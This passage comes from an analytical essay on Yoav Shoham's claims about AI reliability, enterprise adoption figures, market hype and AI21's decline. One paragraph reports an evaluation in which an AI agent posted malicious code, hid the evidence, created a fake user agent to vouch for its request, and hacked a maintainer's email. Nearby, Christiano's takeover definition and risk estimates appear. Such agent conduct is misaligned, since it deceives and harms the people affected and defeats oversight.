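This fear fits badly with his complaint that AI is too dumb, because a cloned voice is dangerous when it is good. But it doesn't have to be dependable. No bank would buy a customer-service product that worked 2% of the time, but if a cloned voice fools only 2% of the people who hear it, a fraudster who makes 100 calls has an 87% chance of finding at least one victim. Unlike a useful product, which often has to be right nearly every time, an attack may need to succeed only once, provided that attempts are cheap and failures go unpunished.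 The unreliability Shoham describes is therefore a much better argument against the utopian forecasts than against the apocalyptic ones.

### Hinton and Christiano in November 2026

Hinton's own argument doesn't require unlimited or flawless machines. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, is closer than he ever believed, and that we don't know how to keep it under control. As Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, he said the central difficulty is that being intelligent is very different from wanting what we want. A system can therefore become more capable without its aims getting closer to ours.

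The main lecturer was Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

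On a podcast published the following week, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. The two forecasts are compatible, since a steady risk of 21% a year comes to about 50% over three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

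Shoham's objection to the word "AGI" doesn't affect this forecast, because Christiano defines a takeover by who is in control, not by whether machines match people at everything. An AI that can't read a clock could still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking and persuasion. The percentages are judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are strong evidence that capability is rising fast, though mathematics is also the field where results are easiest to check.

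He also told the Toronto audience about a case of bad behaviour. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

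"Dumb" is a poor description of that agent. But people found out what it had done, and Shoham could fairly argue that people will probably catch an AI prone to nonsense before it takes over anything. Clumsy attempts also warn people and give them some time to respond. This protection weakens as errors become rarer. If developers achieve the reliability that Shoham wants without also getting the systems' aims right, they will make a takeover easier.

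### Shashua's "alien" moves

Amnon Shashua, who co-founded AI21 with Shoham, now talks about AI quite differently. Shashua spends most of his time on another start-up, doubleAI, whose mission, according to his official Mobileye biography, is to crack "the code of superintelligence".

In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), an interview published in English on December 2, Shashua describes recent weeks as an "AlphaGo Zero moment" in mathematics. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, made "alien" moves that no human would have made. Shashua was most impressed by Claude's proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of what computers can calculate. He says the mathematical tools Claude chose would never have occurred to a human mathematician.

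Each man's outlook suits his company. Shashua's company has raised over $220 million, and Shoham's sells protection against errors. Shashua has more recent evidence, because Shoham gave his CTech interview in the spring, before the run of famous proofs began in July.

Yet Shashua also sees verification as the obstacle. He told Gilad, who interviewed him for the Hebrew edition, that the lack of absolute verification has so far kept the revolution from spreading to software, physics and chemistry. Shashua is willing to speak of superintelligence while AI's greatest successes are still in a field where results can be checked almost perfectly. By Shoham's argument against "AGI", those successes show that machines have become extraordinarily good at one more function.

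## Overinvestment, slow adoption and his own forecasts

In business, Shoham judges progress by production deployment, meaning regular use of a system in a company's operations rather than in a trial. In his February 2025 Fortune article, he described three stages of adoption. In the first, a few companies experiment. In the second, nearly all experiment, but few deploy anything. In the third, deployment becomes widespread too. He thought companies were still in the second stage and would enter the third that year.

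His evidence was that only 6% of companies' generative AI projects reach production, a figure he credited to a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. In March he repeated the figure to Globes and added that some companies test hundreds of projects.

### Where the 6% comes from

The source is *CDO Agenda 2024*, an AWS-sponsored report by Davenport, Bean and Wang. In the summer of 2023, they asked 334 chief data officers, or people in equivalent posts, how their organisations were handling generative AI. Nearly a third said employees were experimenting individually, and 16% said their organisations had banned its use. Only 6% had at least one application in production.

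The 6% is therefore a share of organisations, but Shoham presented it as a share of projects. The trade publication CFO Dive had reported it correctly. If every company ran ten projects and each had a 6% chance of reaching production, about 46% of companies would have at least one in production. Shoham also left out the survey's date and quoted the result about 18 months later as if it were current. Davenport and colleagues did the survey less than a year after ChatGPT came out, when few companies had had time to build anything.

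The figure was probably sound for 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Key Trends in AI and Data Science for 2024* cites a parallel survey by the consultancy Wavestone, in which 5% of companies had deployed generative AI at scale. But newer surveys give much higher numbers. The Letter Two's *Generative AI Becomes Top IT Priority in 2025* (2025) describes one that AWS (2025) ran in January and February 2025, just as Shoham's article appeared. AMD's *Generative AI rapid adoption mixed outcomes* presents another, and ITPro's *Only a handful of generative AI projects make it into production* describes one by Informatica, a data-management company.

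| Source | Respondents | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and colleagues | 334 chief data officers, 2023 | Organisations with an application in production | 6% |
| AWS | 3,739 senior IT decision-makers, 2025 | Organisations that had moved into production | 44% |
| AWS | The same | Experiments from 2024 likely to reach users in 2025 | 20 of 45 |
| AMD | Organisations investing in AI, 2025 | Organisations with generative AI in production | 60% |
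| ITPro | 600 data leaders | AI projects that had reached production | 38% |

The rise from 6% to 44% isn't a clean trend, because the two surveys asked different kinds of executives. AMD's figures are better for showing a trend because they include the previous year's share, 41%. Shoham was talking about projects, for which the two available figures are 44% (20 of 45) and 38%. Both come from companies that sell to this market, and the first is only an expectation, but they are six or seven times his number. He couldn't have known AWS's results in February, since AWS published them in May.

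CTech's *AI will become another employee* reports an October 2025 conference talk in which he cited an MIT study as finding that 95% of AI projects fail. That leaves 5% succeeding, close to the 6% from two years earlier. Deployment could still have grown quickly in between, because a project can reach production without paying for itself.

### Why projects stall

Shoham told Globes that the main reason so few projects launch is that the models are inaccurate. The survey behind his 6% figure can't support this, because Davenport and colleagues gave the data officers a list of possible obstacles that didn't include wrong answers from the model. The closest option was guardrails for effective and responsible use, which 43% chose. Data quality and finding the right use cases came slightly higher, at 46%, and security and privacy slightly lower, at 42%. The respondents manage data, which may be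 one reason they put data quality near the top.

A customer may not be able to tell bad data from a bad model. If a shop's database contains last year's returns policy, a model that reads it perfectly will still give the wrong answer. Shoham wrote in Fortune that access to information was "essentially solved" by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. But the software doesn't correct the documents it finds, and AWS's *2025 CDO insights* reports that 52% of organisations rate their data foundations as inadequate for generative AI. The bank Morgan Stanley put a lot of human work into checking its documents. Compliance staff in its wealth management division review every piece of research, and another team grades other documents for faults such as broken links.

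Shoham has come to give more weight to management as another possible cause. In the October talk he still began with reliability, but he also blamed organisational problems. He said product managers, who have to match what a technology can do with what customers need, have an especially hard job when the technology changes so quickly.

He also takes the cost of running language models seriously, telling CTech in spring 2026, "When you call on a language model, you wake a beast from its den." Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs very little to run for one more customer, while a language model needs costly computing for every answer. Suppose a company charges $20 a month and each request costs it one cent. It makes $15 on a customer who sends 500 requests that month but loses $30 on one who sends 5,000.

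His remedy for unreliability can raise costs. A system that drafts five answers and has a model score each one makes ten model calls instead of one, although it can save money by using smaller models or ordinary code for the easy parts. A manager who cancels a project as too expensive may be objecting to the cost of making it reliable, so cost and unreliability are hard to separate in a survey.

The best evidence that unreliability matters is where companies use AI. In 2023 the data officers' most common priority was customer operations, such as support and chatbots (44%), ahead of software engineering (36%). In AWS's 2025 follow-up, software engineering led adoption, at 61%. The questions weren't identical, and programmers tend to try new tools early. But software engineering's lead is what we would expect if Shoham is right, because programmers can test code before they use it, whereas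 a chatbot's mistakes go straight to the customer.

The French retailer Fnac, an AI21 customer, also started with the safer task. It first used AI21's technology to write product descriptions and later, after gaining confidence, to answer customers who had a problem with a purchase such as a new vacuum cleaner. Unreliability is probably a major cause of slow adoption, especially where mistakes reach customers, but Shoham has no data showing that it is the main one.

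### The forecast of mass deployment

In February 2025, Shoham predicted that AI would become capable that year of "reliably solving complex, real-world problems at scale", and that this would give companies the confidence to deploy it widely.

The first forecast was wrong by his own account. In October he said that mass adoption "won't happen overnight" and that there was still a large gap between running projects and deploying them. In spring 2026 he told CTech that systems people can trust were still a long way off. He thought it might take another two or three years before it was clear what really works.

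The second forecast is harder to score, because he never said how much deployment counts as "mass". If one application per company is enough, most of the organisations in AMD's survey had reached that point in 2025. If "mass" means use throughout an organisation, only 27% had reached it, and 40% expected to by the end of the year. Still, 27% was about double the previous year's share, and adoption was ahead of what organisations had forecast in 2024.

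So companies deployed a good deal of AI without the reliability that Shoham thought they were waiting for. They could choose tasks where mistakes do little harm, or have people check the results. That counts against his three stages, in which a technical advance makes mass deployment possible. Companies seem to adopt AI one task at a time, starting where they can best tolerate or catch its errors.

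Shoham's forecast of mass deployment was hopeful, though he warns others against overpromising. The following month, AI21 launched Maestro, the kind of product he had said would lead to it.

### A "manic-depressive" market

By spring 2026 Shoham was more worried about other people's promises. He told CTech that the market was "manic-depressive", with blind faith in AI on one side and talk of a major correction on the other. "Where there is overpromise, there will also be overcorrection," he said. He thinks that AI is overhyped in the short term but that over the next decade the hype "may actually be insufficient". "Bubble" would therefore be a poor summary of his view, and he does not use the word in that interview, in the Fortune article or in his 2025 remarks to Globes and at the conference.

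These two claims are compatible because investors can be right about how much a technology will earn but wrong about when. For an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in two years is worth about $83 today, but $100 that arrives in ten years is worth only $39. An investor who pays $83 expecting the money in two years, but gets it in ten, has paid more than twice what it was worth.

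Shoham then says that any company that wants to be well placed for the next 10 to 20 years must invest now. This doesn't follow. If a system costs $1 million today and will cost $300,000 in two years, buying it now makes sense only if two years of use are worth more than $700,000. The advice also serves the interests of a company that sells AI.

Shoham cites "software as a service is dead" as an example of a market slogan, and calls the claim sweeping and inaccurate. Software as a service (SaaS) means renting out software over the internet, usually by subscription, and the fear is that AI will make companies that do this redundant. Shoham also says that some companies that blame AI for layoffs had simply hired too many people.

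Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath* (2026) reports that monday.com, Wix and Fiverr were among the Israeli companies that had made deep job cuts by July, after their shares plunged. The cuts don't prove the slogan, since all three companies are still in business. Shoham says he separates the market's reaction from reality, but that is difficult when a falling share price leads a company to lay off staff.

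### The money in late 2026

In the spring, Shoham said people were starting to question whether AI had uses compelling enough to justify the investment. Anthropic's revenue growth removes much of that doubt. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Some of this revenue presumably comes from trials and from start-ups spending their investors' cash, but trials alone are unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise.

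The same accounts support what he says about running costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was only about 3% of revenue. The company's spending commitments are a greater risk. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

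Whether that is reckless depends on growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If it kept rising by 47% a quarter, the company would take in $895 billion within two years. At 5% a quarter, that would take more than six years. Shoham's short-term worry is this kind of gap between what companies invest and what they earn, which a fairly small error about timing could make very wide.

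AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

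These falls fit Shoham's warning, but almost any fall would, because he gave neither a size nor a date. They were an overcorrection only if prices fell below what the companies are worth, which nobody can know yet. Besides hype, investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026).

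The Bank of England's warning in late November was closer to Shoham's view. The Bank said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. But it was also worried about debt, which Shoham doesn't discuss in these interviews. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If demand disappoints, both companies and their lenders can lose money at once, so a correction could hurt even people who never believed the hype.

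### What AI21 stood to gain

Shoham's diagnosis suits AI21, because a company held back by unreliable models may buy Maestro, while one held back by messy data needs to clean it first. His factual mistakes have also favored AI21. The 6% success rate he gave for projects exaggerated the problem, and his claim of "almost zero errors" probably overstated his own model's accuracy. One Zero, the bank he offered as an example, is another of Shashua's ventures, so it was not an independent customer. A July 2026 analysis in Globes lists the bank's losses among Shashua's setbacks.

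Shoham and Leyton-Brown published their standard for ridiculous answers in 2024, before Maestro existed as a product. About five years after AI21's founding, he told VentureBeat in *AI21 Labs co-founder says we usually win when competing with OpenAI* that he and his partners had created the company because deep learning for language was "not sufficient". This timing suggests that he built the product to fit his diagnosis and is sincere, though even sincere founders can be slow to notice evidence against the idea they have built a company on.

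AI21 has since struggled. CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* reported that its talks with the chipmaker Nvidia, at a reported valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, had failed. AI21 then negotiated with Nebius, an AI cloud company. In April, Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026) reported that AI21 was looking for a buyer after its language models failed to penetrate the market, though Maestro was having some success.

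CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reports that the Nebius talks collapsed in May and AI21 cut its staff from about 180 to 70. Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reports that the company blamed developments in the AI field and stopped selling language models. AI21 kept Maestro and signed a commercial agreement with Nebius. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites sources who said Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars in an arrangement similar to an "acquihire", in which the buyer mainly wants the staff.

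Reports differ on how much AI21 had raised. אורבך (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, puts it at $636 million, close to the $600 million in CTech's spring interview. But the $636 million includes a $300 million round that never closed, according to CTech's *AI21 Labs*. Without that round, the total is $336 million, the figure Shoham gave Globes in March 2025.

Shashua announced in July that he was leaving the company and its board. He then said, in Ynet's *אמנון שעשוע* (2026), that he had effectively left three or four years earlier and had only recently made it formal. This is hard to reconcile with Shoham's account in the spring, when he called Shashua "our chairman" and said Shashua had been involved in strategy and technology. In November, Shoham and Goshen told Gilad that they had gone through "five stages of grief in an hour". They discussed their mistakes at the company,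 which had changed its business focus four times, and a new product that Nvidia has embraced.

A company can fail for reasons unrelated to its founder's argument. AI21 had far less money than its rivals. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $336 million in less than two days. Success would not have proved Shoham right either, because customers sometimes buy products that don't work.

The crisis does provide evidence against a narrower belief, that businesses would choose a specialist in reliability over the makers of the strongest models. Shoham told Globes in 2025 that enterprises don't pay much attention to model rankings. Yet AI21 gave up selling models in a year when Anthropic's sales rose twelvefold. Perhaps companies care more about general ability than he thought. Or perhaps the large suppliers now build the tools and checks he recommends into their own products. In that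 case he was right about what customers needed, but they could get it from those suppliers instead of a specialist.
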